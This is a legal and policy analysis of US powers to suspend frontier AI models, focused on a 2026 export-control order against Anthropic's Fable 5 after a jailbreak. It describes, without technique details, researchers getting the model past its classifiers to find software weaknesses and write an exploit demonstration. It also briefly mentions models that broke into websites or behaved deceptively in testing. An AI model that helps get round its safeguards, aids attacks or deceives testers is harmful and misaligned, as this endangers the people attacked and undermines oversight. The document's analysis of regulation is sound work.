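Most of the public evidence about the jailbreak comes from Anthropic. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon's researchers got the model to identify several software weaknesses and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones found the same weaknesses, and all eight models tested on the exploit produced the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that an ordinary defender would ask.

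The government has published no evidence of its own. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within Commerce. He told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler said that such assessments were the job of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers later tested the original and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

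The jailbreak looks minor given these facts, but officials may still have been right to worry. An administration official told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos. If so, even a small flaw in Fable 5's safeguards might have led to a larger one that gave users abilities no other public model offered. Anthropic responds that it had set its classifiers to block many harmless requests as a margin of safety. A narrow jailbreak could therefore get some of those requests through without unlocking dangerous abilities, and nobody had found a jailbreak that unlocked those abilities broadly.

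To fix the problem, Anthropic added a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests during ordinary programming more often. The company promised the government earlier access to future models, faster reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

It is unclear which of these steps ended the ban. Sacks had said that the government wanted the jailbreak patched. Press accounts described officials demanding safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build. Another official told Axios (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026) that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses, a condition that had little to do with Anthropic's engineering. The settlement produced no published standard for imposing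 or lifting such an order, as Maldonado points out, so the next company that receives an order will not know what it has to fix.

### What the shutdown cost users

Anthropic's other models stayed online, so most customers could switch to an older version of Claude. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, which limited how much businesses depended on it. Even so, according to Maldonado, British lawmakers noted that hospitals, companies and researchers were using it when access ended.

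Some of the people who lost access were working on security. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was evaluating both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Organizations using Mythos 5 to find weaknesses in their own systems had to stop. Anthropic's foreign employees could not use Mythos 5 until June 26 or Fable 5 until June 30, which may have slowed the repair the government wanted.

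The loss was more serious for Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. Legion is American, but some of its programmers are Canadians who work from Canada. It had used Fable 5 to build and run its product. In its later lawsuit, it called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential," according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

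Maldonado also expects longer-term harm. Careful customers will pay for a second supplier or hesitate to use the best American models in critical work, and foreign customers may prefer Chinese open-weight models that the US government cannot switch off. This is a prediction, but European officials did express frustration during the shutdown at depending on decisions made in Washington.

### How the legal mechanism works

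The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of civilian products that also have military or intelligence uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations. It can put a product on a public control list or require a license for particular buyers and uses.

BIS can act faster by sending an is-informed letter, which tells one company that it now needs a license for certain exports. The requirement applies immediately, and BIS does not have to publish a proposed rule or wait for comments. BIS has regularly used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains. The letter to Anthropic was unusual because it covered every foreign person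 in the world.

According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick cited two legal grounds:

- *Emerging technology.* Under 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), Commerce can control emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).
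- *Military intelligence.* Under 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), BIS can require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

The order also reached people inside the United States through the rule on deemed exports. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person in California, the rule treats the release as an export to that person's home country. "Foreign person" broadly means anyone who is not a US citizen or permanent resident, along with companies incorporated abroad.

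The order was therefore lawful only if three conditions are met. The models, or something they deliver to users, must be a kind of item the Act covers. Answering a foreign person's prompt must count as exporting or releasing that item. And at least one of the two grounds must support a ban on serving foreigners everywhere.

### Whether a model counts as technology

The Act defines technology as information "necessary for the development, production or use" of a product. A model's weights fit this definition fairly well, since anyone who has them can run the model. In January 2025, a Biden administration rule put the weights of some advanced models on the control list. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind that rule, so Commerce had no current listing to rely on when it wrote to Anthropic.

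Lutnick's letter named the models and did not mention their weights. Mayer Brown believes this would be the first time Commerce has treated a whole model as controlled technology, and notes that Lutnick did not identify which controlled products the models help people develop or use. The regulations' definition of technology has included the word "models" since at least 1996, but the word refers to something else there.

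An export control on the weights alone would have done little, because customers of a hosted model never receive the weights. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) observes that such a control would mainly affect foreign employees at Anthropic, some of whom might be needed to repair the model.

Commerce could instead classify a model as software, but that would weaken the order inside the United States. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write and read, but not object code, which computers run. A company may therefore let a foreign person in California use a finished program without that counting as an export, and a running AI model is more like a finished program than like source code.

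### Whether remote use counts as an export

The government's case is weakest on whether remote use of software counts as an export. BIS issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 on software that customers use over the internet. It concluded that remote use is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. The opinions were still on the BIS website in June 2026, and Mayer Brown reports that companies have widely relied on them.

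A 2016 BIS rule supports the same conclusion. BIS explained at the time that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that the mere possibility of accessing a technology is not one either. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* applies this reasoning to Fable 5, whose users type a prompt and receive an answer without seeing the weights, design or code. It says that calling this exchange a release of the model would be "a considerable stretch."

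Commerce could reply that a model's answers can help others reproduce it. In distillation, a company sends a model many questions and uses the answers to train its own model. Anthropic has often accused Chinese companies of doing this. But people can also reconstruct source code from object code with enough work, and the deemed-export rule still excludes object code. Because distillation takes so many questions, it would more easily justify limits on heavy or suspicious use than a ban on a single question from a student in France.

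A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would amend the export-control statute to let BIS regulate foreigners' remote use of controlled items. The House passed it in January 2026, and it was still pending at the end of June. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown treat the bill as a sign that current law does not cover remote use. The bill is reasonable evidence of that but not proof, because legislators sometimes write bills to confirm a power that an agency may already have.

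If the bill became law, it would remove much of the doubt about Commerce's power to block foreign users. Commerce would still have to show that the model was a controlled item. The bill would give Commerce no power over Americans who use the model in the United States.

### Whether the cited powers reach every foreigner

BIS's military-intelligence rule, *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, lists Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, among others. The rule was not written to restrict Canada or France, but Lutnick's order covered users in both.

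Commerce can argue that an order covering only Russia would be easy to get around for an online service, because a Russian intelligence officer could open an account through a company in Canada. Mayer Brown accepts that the risk from foreign intelligence services has a factual basis, given what the models can reportedly do. But if the possibility of an intermediary justifies a worldwide order, the rule's list of countries no longer limits anything. Previous letters dealt with this risk by naming suspicious buyers.

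The emerging-technology statute has no such list, so it fits a worldwide order better, but it poses a procedural problem. The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense § 4817* allows controls on technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". That subsection requires several departments to identify the technology together, through a process that includes a period for public comment. Nobody has pointed to a completed process that identified Fable 5 or similar models.

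On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick about this in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). Kessler partly answered in his July testimony. He confirmed that the order had not gone through interagency review and said none was required, because BIS does not need other departments' approval to issue an is-informed letter. That may be correct for the military-intelligence rule, but it does not explain how Commerce could use the emerging-technology statute before anyone had identified the technology. The statute mentions is-informed letters as a possible "interim" control, which suggests that Congress wanted Commerce to be able to act quickly, but even the interim controls apply to identified technology.

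Commerce needed to act quickly and worldwide, but the rule it could use overnight applied only to particular countries, and the statute that could cover the whole world required a slower process first.

### Exceptions for published software and information

Export rules do not cover software that a developer has published. The Harvard essay calls this exception a "plausible out" for Anthropic, since anyone could sign up for Fable 5. The obvious problem is that Anthropic kept the weights secret and published only a way to use the model. Anthropic would also have to reconcile this argument with its stronger one, that customers never receive the model. The exception fits open-weight models much better, because their developers publish the weights.

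A separate exception in the main emergency-powers statute protects "informational materials" such as books and films. The Harvard essay says export-control rules lack this limit. That is true in general, but a clause in the emerging-technology statute forbids Commerce to use that statute against anything the exception covers. If a court decided that a model's answers are informational materials, Commerce could not use that statute to justify the order.

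### The best case for Commerce

Rozenshtein offers the government a way around the problem of remote use. Commerce could treat some of the model's answers, rather than the whole model, as the technology. If a model explains how to build or operate a controlled hacking tool, the explanation may be information "necessary" for using that tool. Because the user receives the answer, Commerce would not need to stretch the meaning of "release".

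Commerce would then have to justify blocking every answer to stop a few. It could say that nobody knows in advance which prompts will produce controlled information, so the only safe course is to block foreign users until the company's filters work. The legal question would then depend on how well Fable 5's filters worked, and Commerce would be under pressure to produce the evidence it has so far kept to itself.

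The Harvard essay objects that Lutnick's letter named the models but did not identify particular answers or the controlled products they might relate to. It adds that answers the model has not yet written are only potentially available, and BIS has said that potential access is not a release. A new letter could fix the first problem by describing the dangerous answers precisely. Such a letter would probably be easier to defend and would disrupt fewer people, because a company could comply by blocking those answers.

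The Act's statement of policy calls for regulating the release of critical technologies to foreigners "regardless of the nature of the underlying transaction", according to the U.S. Code. This supports the view that an online subscription should not escape export controls, though it still assumes that something has been released. Another part of the Act requires the president to control what Americans do in connection with foreign military intelligence services, and BIS wrote rules under it in January 2021. Because this power covers Americans' activities, it does not depend on the meaning of "export". It could therefore be a firmer basis for stopping a company from serving a known Russian or Chinese agency, but it would be a poor basis for stopping the company from serving everyone abroad.

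Lawyers disagree about the strength of the government's case. Rozenshtein finds its legal framework at least plausible on its face, while Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". But Rozenshtein also doubts that all remote use is an export, so their views are closer than they sound. Under the current rules, Commerce has a good argument for controlling weights, a reasonable one for controlling specific dangerous answers, and a weak one for blocking every foreign user of a hosted model.

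### A company that can sort its users

The biggest limit on this power would remain even if Commerce won all of these arguments. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the directive did not order a general public shutdown. In export law, the phrase "transfer (in-country)" in Lutnick's letter means a change of user or use within a foreign country, so it does not cover sales between Americans. Anthropic was free to keep serving any American whose nationality it could confirm, but it had no reliable way to confirm nationality on a Friday evening, and serving the wrong person could have been a crime.

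Suppose the company in the invented case has already checked the identity documents of all its 40 million users. Of the 25 million in the United States, 2 million are foreign persons. On Friday evening, Commerce sends the company a letter with the same wording it used for Anthropic. The table shows who would lose the model if courts upheld the whole order, and who would if they upheld only the ban on service abroad.

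| Users | Number | Whole order upheld | Only the ban on service abroad upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| People outside the United States, including Americans | 15 million | Lose access | Lose access |
| Foreign persons in the United States | 2 million | Lose access | Keep access |
| Citizens and permanent residents in the United States | 23 million | Keep access | Keep access |

The company could comply within hours and still have 23 million users. An American criminal, or a foreign one with a stolen American account, could still use the model to prepare attacks. The order might be worth issuing because it would make attacks from abroad harder, but it would not take the model offline.

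Few companies could sort users this well today. A developer can estimate a user's location from their internet address, but not their nationality. People who reach the model through another company's app are even harder to check, so a cautious developer might close the API and serve only verified accounts.

After the June order, developers are likely to prepare for another one like it, which would make it less effective as a shutdown. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. The approved list of June 26 showed that a company can serve known institutions while blocking everyone else.

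Export controls are poorly suited to a chatbot that encourages self-harm. The people in danger are customers, many of them American, and officials would have trouble describing the problem as one of foreign military intelligence.

With the open-weight model, a foreign user receives the weights themselves, so there is little doubt that a transfer takes place. But once anyone can download the weights, as in the invented case, the export rules probably don't cover them because of the exception for published software.

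### The Legion lawsuit and the limits on court review

Anthropic called the order disproportionate but chose to negotiate. Legion LegalTech sued the government on June 23 in federal court in Washington, D.C. It asked a judge to cancel the order and planned to seek a preliminary injunction. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the export-control statute and violated the Administrative Procedure Act, which normally lets people challenge federal agencies' decisions. Legion also argued that the model and its answers were protected informational materials.

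Commerce lifted the controls a week later, and no ruling in the case appears to have been reported. Legion had asked for the order to end, so once it did, the government could argue that there was nothing left to decide. Legion could reply by citing *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), in which the U.S. Supreme Court held that the government cannot end a lawsuit just by stopping the challenged conduct, unless it shows that it will not resume it. On June 26, Lutnick had expressly reserved the right to tighten the controls, although that was before he lifted them.

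A company that sued while an order was still in force could not get it canceled under the Administrative Procedure Act merely because the evidence was thin or the explanation poor. Section 4821 of the export-control statute exempts Commerce's decisions from most of that Act, including the part that lets judges strike down arbitrary decisions.

A company can still argue that the order violates the Constitution, for example by restricting speech or by punishing the company for its opinions. Anthropic had already argued that the Pentagon's supply-chain designation punished it for its opinions, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's public celebration of the export order might have helped it make the same argument against that order. Sacks denied that the two disputes were connected.

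A company can also argue that Commerce clearly went beyond what the statute allows, but this argument is hard to win. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to block Commerce from putting a Chinese textile company on an export blacklist. The court required the company to show that Commerce had violated a clear and specific prohibition, and a debatable reading of the statute was not enough. The ban on controlling informational materials might count as such a prohibition, but it applies only to the emerging-technology ground, so a company would also have to overcome the military-intelligence ground to defeat the whole order.

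Commerce can therefore use a doubtful reading of export law for some time before a court stops it. According to S&P Global, Kessler told the House committee in July that companies had learned that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model whose developer stays out of the voluntary process.

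## Using the Federal Trade Commission's consumer protection powers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, can act against an American company over harm to its American customers, even when the case has no foreign link. But it cannot take a model offline just by sending a letter, as the Commerce Department did. The FTC has to show, in its own hearings or before a federal judge, that the company broke the law.

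The FTC usually relies on Section 5 of the *Federal Trade Commission Act* (1914), which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". The ban is not limited to particular products, so it can apply to a general-purpose model. It also covers business conduct inside the United States that harms people abroad, so an order could end foreign access too.

### Deceptive claims about a model

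A company deceives consumers if it says, leaves out or does something that is likely to mislead people who are acting reasonably. The point must also be material, meaning likely to affect people's choices. Suppose a company advertises its chatbot as safe for teenagers, although the chatbot encouraged self-harm in the company's own tests. Parents care whether the claim is true and have no obvious reason to doubt it. The FTC would not have to prove that the company meant to mislead them.

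The FTC could bring a similar case if a developer broke a promise in its published safety framework. It would have to show that the promise mattered to customers, which may be difficult because few people read these documents before they subscribe.

Even a strong deception case may leave the model online. The usual remedy is an order to stop making the false claim, and a company can often comply by rewriting its advertising. Jung (2026) also argues in *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited* that many of a model's answers are outside the FTC's power over deception, because the agency "polices business practices, not publishing". A hidden advertisement in an answer would count as a business practice, unlike an opinion about politics.

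### The three-part test for unfairness

A practice can be unfair even if the company has told customers the truth. Under Section 5(n) of the Act, a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and the benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh the injury.

The word "likely" lets the FTC act before anyone is hurt. In a 1980 policy statement, the agency said that health and safety risks can be substantial injuries but that emotional distress alone ordinarily is not. A chatbot that encourages suicide could therefore meet the first condition, while one that only upsets people probably would not. Rare injuries can also qualify. In 1984 the Commission ruled that International Harvester had acted unfairly by failing to warn farmers about a rare but potentially fatal accident in which hot fuel sprayed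 from its tractors.

On the second condition, the company will say that users can close the app. The FTC could answer that children and people in a crisis may not recognize the danger until the conversations have affected them. In a cyberattack, the injured person might be a patient whose hospital has lost its records. A patient who has never used the model could have done nothing to avoid the harm.

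Whether the third condition is met depends on how the FTC describes the practice. If the practice is offering the model at all, the company can count everything its users do with it as a benefit. It can count only the benefits that a filter would destroy if the practice is offering the model without a working filter. The FTC would find this narrower case easier to win, but a judge would then naturally order the company to add the filter and allow it to keep running the model.

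For example, the FTC sued Neovi in 2006 over Qchex, a website that let customers create and send checks. Fraudsters had used it to draw on other people's bank accounts. In 2009, the trial judge ordered Neovi to verify that customers controlled the accounts they drew on before it offered the service again. Neovi argued that the fraudsters had caused the harm. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), a federal appeals court held the company responsible because it had created and delivered the checks without properly verifying who controlled the accounts.

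### An administrative complaint

The FTC's traditional procedure begins when the commissioners vote to issue a complaint because they have reason to believe that a company is violating Section 5. The company gets at least 30 days' notice of a hearing, where an administrative law judge, who works for the agency, hears the evidence and makes an initial decision. Either side can appeal to the commissioners, who may issue a cease-and-desist order requiring the company to end the practice.

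The company can then ask a federal appeals court to overturn the order. The order generally takes effect 60 days after the company receives it unless the Commission or a court puts it on hold. A company that violates a final order can owe more than $50,000 for each violation.

Contested cases take years. The FTC issued a complaint against LabMD, a medical testing company, in August 2013 over its data security. The administrative law judge dismissed the case in November 2015, the commissioners reversed that decision in July 2016, and an appeals court threw out their order in June 2018. The Commission moved faster against Intuit, the maker of the tax software TurboTax, but still took 22 months, from March 2022 to January 2024, to order the company to stop advertising the software as free when most people did not qualify for the free version.

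The company can normally carry on as before during these proceedings, so an official who wanted a model taken offline within a week would have to go to court.

### A suit under Section 13(b)

Section 13(b) lets the FTC ask a federal judge to stop a practice while its own case continues. The agency must have reason to believe that a company is violating the law or is about to. It can ask for a temporary restraining order, which usually lasts days or weeks, and then for a preliminary injunction.

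The judge decides whether an order would be in the public interest by "weighing the equities and considering the Commission's likelihood of ultimate success", according to the text on OpenJurist. Weighing the equities means comparing the harm from granting the order with the harm from refusing it. The FTC does not have to prove its whole case at this stage, and courts have generally not required it to show irreparable harm, which a private company would have to show. In *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held the federal labor agency to the stricter private standard. Companies have argued that the FTC should meet it too, although Section 13(b) is worded differently from the labor statute.

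If the FTC has not already issued an administrative complaint, it must issue one by a deadline the judge sets, no more than 20 days after the order. If it misses the deadline, the order ends. The FTC can avoid this step by asking the court for a permanent injunction, which the section allows "in proper cases".

Courts can act quickly under this section. In June 2009 the FTC sued Pricewert, a web-hosting company that did business as 3FN, for unfair practices, alleging that it knowingly hosted spyware, child sexual abuse images and servers that criminals used to control hijacked computers. Within days, a federal judge in California issued a restraining order and told the companies that connected 3FN to the internet to cut it off. The judge made the shutdown permanent the following year.

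The 3FN case is useful to an official because the judge shut down a whole online service with an order that also covered the outside companies keeping it running. A similar order could name the cloud companies that resell a model. But the FTC accused 3FN of recruiting criminals as customers and protecting them from complaints. A leading AI developer would have millions of law-abiding customers, a plausible defense and lawyers ready to appear in court the same day.

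The first stage of the Intuit case is a better guide to how a judge might treat such a company. In March 2022 the FTC asked for a quick order against the TurboTax advertisements, and a judge refused less than four weeks later. Most people had filed their taxes by then, and Intuit had withdrawn several of the advertisements the judge found most troubling. An AI developer could similarly pause its model or add a filter before the hearing. That would weaken the FTC's request for an injunction but also give officials some of what they wanted.

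### Orders to delete models

The FTC has made several companies delete models or stop using them. Most of them, including Everalbum, WW and its subsidiary Kurbo, Rite Aid and Rytr, agreed to consent orders. A company that agrees to a consent order accepts binding terms, usually without admitting that it broke the law. The Commission publishes a proposed administrative settlement for public comment before making it final.

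| Company and year | What the FTC alleged | Main terms | Difference from withdrawing a general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum (2021) | Misled users of its photo app about facial recognition and kept photos from closed accounts | Delete those photos and the facial recognition models built with users' pictures | The FTC objected to how the company got and kept the data, and the app had already closed |
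| WW and Kurbo (2022) | Collected children's data through a weight-loss app without proper parental consent | Delete the data and any algorithms built from it, and pay $1.5 million | The case rested on a children's privacy law and a narrow set of data |
| Rite Aid (2023) | Used facial recognition that wrongly marked shoppers as likely thieves | Stop using the technology for security or surveillance for five years, and delete the images and models | The order bound one user of the technology, and its makers could still sell it |
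| Rytr (2024) | Sold an AI writing tool that customers could use to produce fake reviews | Stop offering any service that writes reviews or testimonials | The order removed one feature and left the rest of the product available |

The FTC has also imposed a deletion order without a company's agreement. In December 2019 it ordered Cambridge Analytica, the political consulting firm that had harvested Facebook users' data, to delete the data and any algorithms derived from it. The order was uncontested because the firm was bankrupt and had not answered the complaint.

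Model deletion resembles permanent withdrawal, but the legal reason for it was that a company should not keep what it made from unlawfully obtained data. A model can be dangerous even if its developer obtained all its training data lawfully. The FTC could look for a privacy violation in the training of a dangerous model and demand deletion on that ground, but the company would point out that the violation was unrelated to the danger and that the disputed data was a tiny part of the training data.

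Rite Aid is the closest precedent because the FTC objected to what the system did to people. The agency brought an unfairness claim over weak safeguards, alleging that the drugstore chain had failed to test the system's accuracy before using it and that staff had followed, searched or accused innocent customers as a result. But Rite Aid had stopped using the system in 2020, three years before the settlement, so it had little to lose by agreeing to the ban. A developer asked to give up its main product would have far more reason to fight.

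### The Rytr order and its reversal

The FTC sued Rytr in September 2024. Some subscribers had used its tool to generate tens of thousands of reviews, and the agency argued that fake reviews were the tool's "likely only use", according to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*. Rytr had not posted the reviews itself, but the agency relied partly on the idea that a company can break the law by giving others the means to deceive people, according to JD Supra's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider*.

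Two Republican commissioners dissented. One, Andrew Ferguson, objected to treating an AI tool as illegal merely because someone might use it for fraud. He became chairman in January 2025. That July, the Trump administration used its AI Action Plan to tell the FTC to review its existing orders and seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *FTC sets aside Rytr final order*.

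The FTC canceled the Rytr order in December 2025, a year after making it final, concluding that the facts in the original complaint did not amount to a violation of Section 5. Rytr had not asked a court to decide the question, so the reversal came entirely from a change in who ran the agency. By the count in Frankfurt Kurnit's *No More Rytr's Block*, the FTC reopened more orders in 2025 than in any earlier year.

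The FTC's original theory in Rytr would have been hard to apply to a general-purpose model even if the Commission had kept it. The FTC had argued that the review tool had little or no legitimate use, which nobody could say about a model that millions of people use for ordinary work. The reversal makes such a case even harder, because a developer can now cite it against the Commission.

### Whether releasing an unsafe model is itself unfair

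The FTC's most promising legal argument comes from its data-security cases. For more than two decades, the agency has argued that a company acts unfairly if it collects personal information and fails to take reasonable steps to protect it. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* suggests that the FTC could similarly argue that a developer acts unfairly if it releases a model without following good safety practices.

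The leading case involved the Wyndham hotel group. Hackers broke into its computer systems three times in 2008 and 2009 and stole payment-card details from more than 600,000 customers, according to the FTC's complaint. Wyndham argued that unfairness did not cover cybersecurity and that the FTC had never told companies what the law required. In 2015 a federal appeals court rejected both arguments. It added that a company can still be responsible for a foreseeable attack even though criminals carried it out. Wyndham settled later that year, more than three years after the FTC sued.

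An AI developer can foresee that users will try to jailbreak its model, just as a company with weak computer security can foresee that hackers will attack it. In both cases, the company can reduce the risk more cheaply than the people who might be hurt. An FTC lawyer could use a developer's own test results to show that it knew about the danger, and competitors' safeguards to show what was reasonable.

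But the hotel's own customers had lost their data, and by 2008 there was ample published guidance on basic security, some of it from the FTC. AI developers still disagree about which safeguards a powerful model needs and how well they should work. It may be impossible to build a model that resists every jailbreak, so the FTC would have to explain why one company's imperfect filter was unfair and another's was acceptable. The FTC could write a general rule first, but Jung estimates that the special procedure Congress requires could easily take years.

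FTC orders must also be specific. In 2018, an appeals court canceled an FTC order requiring LabMD to adopt a "reasonable" security program because the company could not tell what the order required. An order telling an AI developer to use "reasonable safeguards" could fail for the same reason. An order to stop offering a named model would be clear, but the FTC would have to justify a much harsher remedy. The easiest order to defend might name the dangerous behavior and suspend the model until testers could no longer produce that behavior by agreed methods.

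Courts might also doubt that Congress meant a law about unfair business practices to control the release of advanced AI, and a developer would probably raise a free-speech defense. These objections make it unlikely that the FTC could use its authority over unfair practices as a general licensing system for AI, but it could still bring a case involving clear injuries, ignored warnings and an available fix.

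### The FTC's recent investigations and policy

The FTC has investigated AI chatbots several times, mostly by demanding documents. In 2023 it asked OpenAI for its advertising, its statements about ChatGPT's accuracy and risks, and any research on how well customers understood them, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC investigates possible ChatGPT harms*.

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies that offer companion chatbots, including Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they limit harm to children, enforce age restrictions, inform parents and use what people tell the chatbots. The commissioners approved the orders 3–0. The FTC used its power to study an industry, which does not require it to suspect anyone of breaking the law. Claims Journal (2025) noted that such a study usually leads to a report and can take years.

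The FTC began a more serious investigation in 2026. On September 30 it confirmed that it was examining safety risks at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, according to *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026). On October 14 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are legally binding requests for evidence that often come before a lawsuit. Each demand is more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to *Scoop* (Curi, 2026). The FTC also planned to make senior executives testify. This evidence could help it prepare an injunction suit more quickly in a later emergency.

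Ferguson has publicly opposed AI regulation but shown a willingness to punish companies. Walker reports that he has accused leading developers of frightening the public to win rules that would keep out smaller competitors. Bolt (2026) reports in *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About 'Rogue' AI* that he has also said the people behind "rogue" AI will have to answer for it. According to Curi, Ferguson agrees that companies should not release unsafe systems. These statements can be reconciled with the Rytr reversal because in Rytr the FTC blamed a company for what customers might do with its tool, while the 2026 investigation followed incidents in which models themselves had broken into websites or behaved deceptively during testing.

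The agency's routine AI cases are still mostly about false advertising. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) completed settlements with Cox Media Group and two other firms, which agreed to pay $930,000 in total over claims about an AI marketing service that supposedly listened to people's conversations.

On July 1, 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement that could complicate safety work. It says developers are probably deceiving customers if they steer a model's answers toward goals customers do not expect, unless they clearly disclose this. The agency aimed the proposal at companies that alter answers to comply with state AI laws, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) objects that the proposal identifies no deceived consumer and treats editorial choices as fraud. Read literally, the proposal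 might also cover a company that quietly added a safety filter at the government's request, though the company could probably protect itself by announcing the filter.

The president also has more control over the Commission than in the past. Congress set it up with five commissioners, whom the president could fire only for reasons such as neglect of duty. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ended that protection, ruling 6–3 that Trump had lawfully fired Democratic commissioner Rebecca Slaughter in March 2025, according to NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

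By December 2025, the only remaining commissioners were Ferguson and Mark Meador, both Republicans (Broadband Breakfast, *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr*, 2025). Meador was still a commissioner in September 2026 (Keith, *FTC's Mark Meador Takes a Few Jabs at Lina Khan*, 2026), and Ferguson also co-chairs the administration's Super Intelligence Force.

A president who wants a model offline can therefore expect the Commission to cooperate, and two commissioners can approve a lawsuit by phone. But a judge may be more suspicious of a sudden case against a company that has quarreled with the president. The FTC may also cancel a settlement after a change of administration, as it did with the Rytr order.

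### The cyberattack model over a weekend

In the hypothetical case of the model that helps with cyberattacks, the FTC could vote to sue on Friday night and ask a judge for a temporary restraining order on Saturday. Its lawyers would need sworn evidence from the government testers. If the tests were classified, they would also need a way to show the results to the judge and the company.

The legal theory is awkward because the people most at risk are not the company's customers. Neovi and 3FN show that the FTC can sometimes protect such people. If criminals used the model to empty bank accounts, the account holders would be injured consumers. An attack on a military network or a power company's control system could be far more serious, but the FTC would have to describe it as an injury to consumers. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* reports that commentators have called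 Section 5 an "awkward tool" for national security dangers. The FTC has little experience judging such dangers.

A judge would also have to weigh the model's value to security engineers against attacks that had not yet happened. With experts on both sides and millions of customers about to lose a service, the judge would probably want a hearing before ordering a shutdown, so the model would most likely still be online on Sunday night. The FTC might obtain an injunction within a few weeks, but it would probably just require the company to block the dangerous requests.

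### The chatbot that encourages self-harm

The FTC has a much better case over the chatbot that encourages some of its users to harm themselves. The injured people are the company's own customers, and a risk of death is plainly substantial. The conversations are evidence that a judge can read without a security clearance or a software expert. If the company had advertised the chatbot as supportive or safe for teenagers, the FTC could add a deception claim.

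The company would still dispute the cause of each injury, since people who harm themselves often had serious problems before they used a chatbot. In August 2025 the parents of a California student sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had isolated their son from his family and helped him plan his suicide. To win damages, the parents have to prove what caused his death. The FTC would need to prove only that the chatbot was likely to injure users, so a pattern across many conversations could be enough. Internal messages showing that employees had noticed the pattern and left the chatbot unchanged would strengthen the FTC's case.

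A judge could act within days if the danger to children was clear and the company refused to change anything. But the judge would look for the least disruptive order that protected users, such as one requiring the company to restore an earlier version, bar minors, or end conversations about suicide and direct the person to a crisis line. The FTC would have a good argument for suspending the whole model only if these steps had failed or the company could not show that they worked.

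## Using product recalls and sector regulators

Product safety agencies can act faster than the FTC, and some can stop sales before holding a hearing. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) covers household goods. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) have stronger powers over medical devices, cars and aircraft. Each agency can act only against the kinds of product Congress assigned to it, and Congress has not assigned general-purpose AI models to any of them.

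### Whether software is a consumer product

The CPSC's authority depends on how the *Consumer Product Safety Act* (1972) defines a consumer product. The definition covers "any article, or component part thereof" that a company makes or distributes for consumers to use at home, at school, in recreation "or otherwise". It excludes vehicles, aircraft, drugs, medical devices and food. It also excludes articles that consumers do not customarily buy or use, so a developer could argue that an API for software companies falls outside it even if a chatbot app does not.

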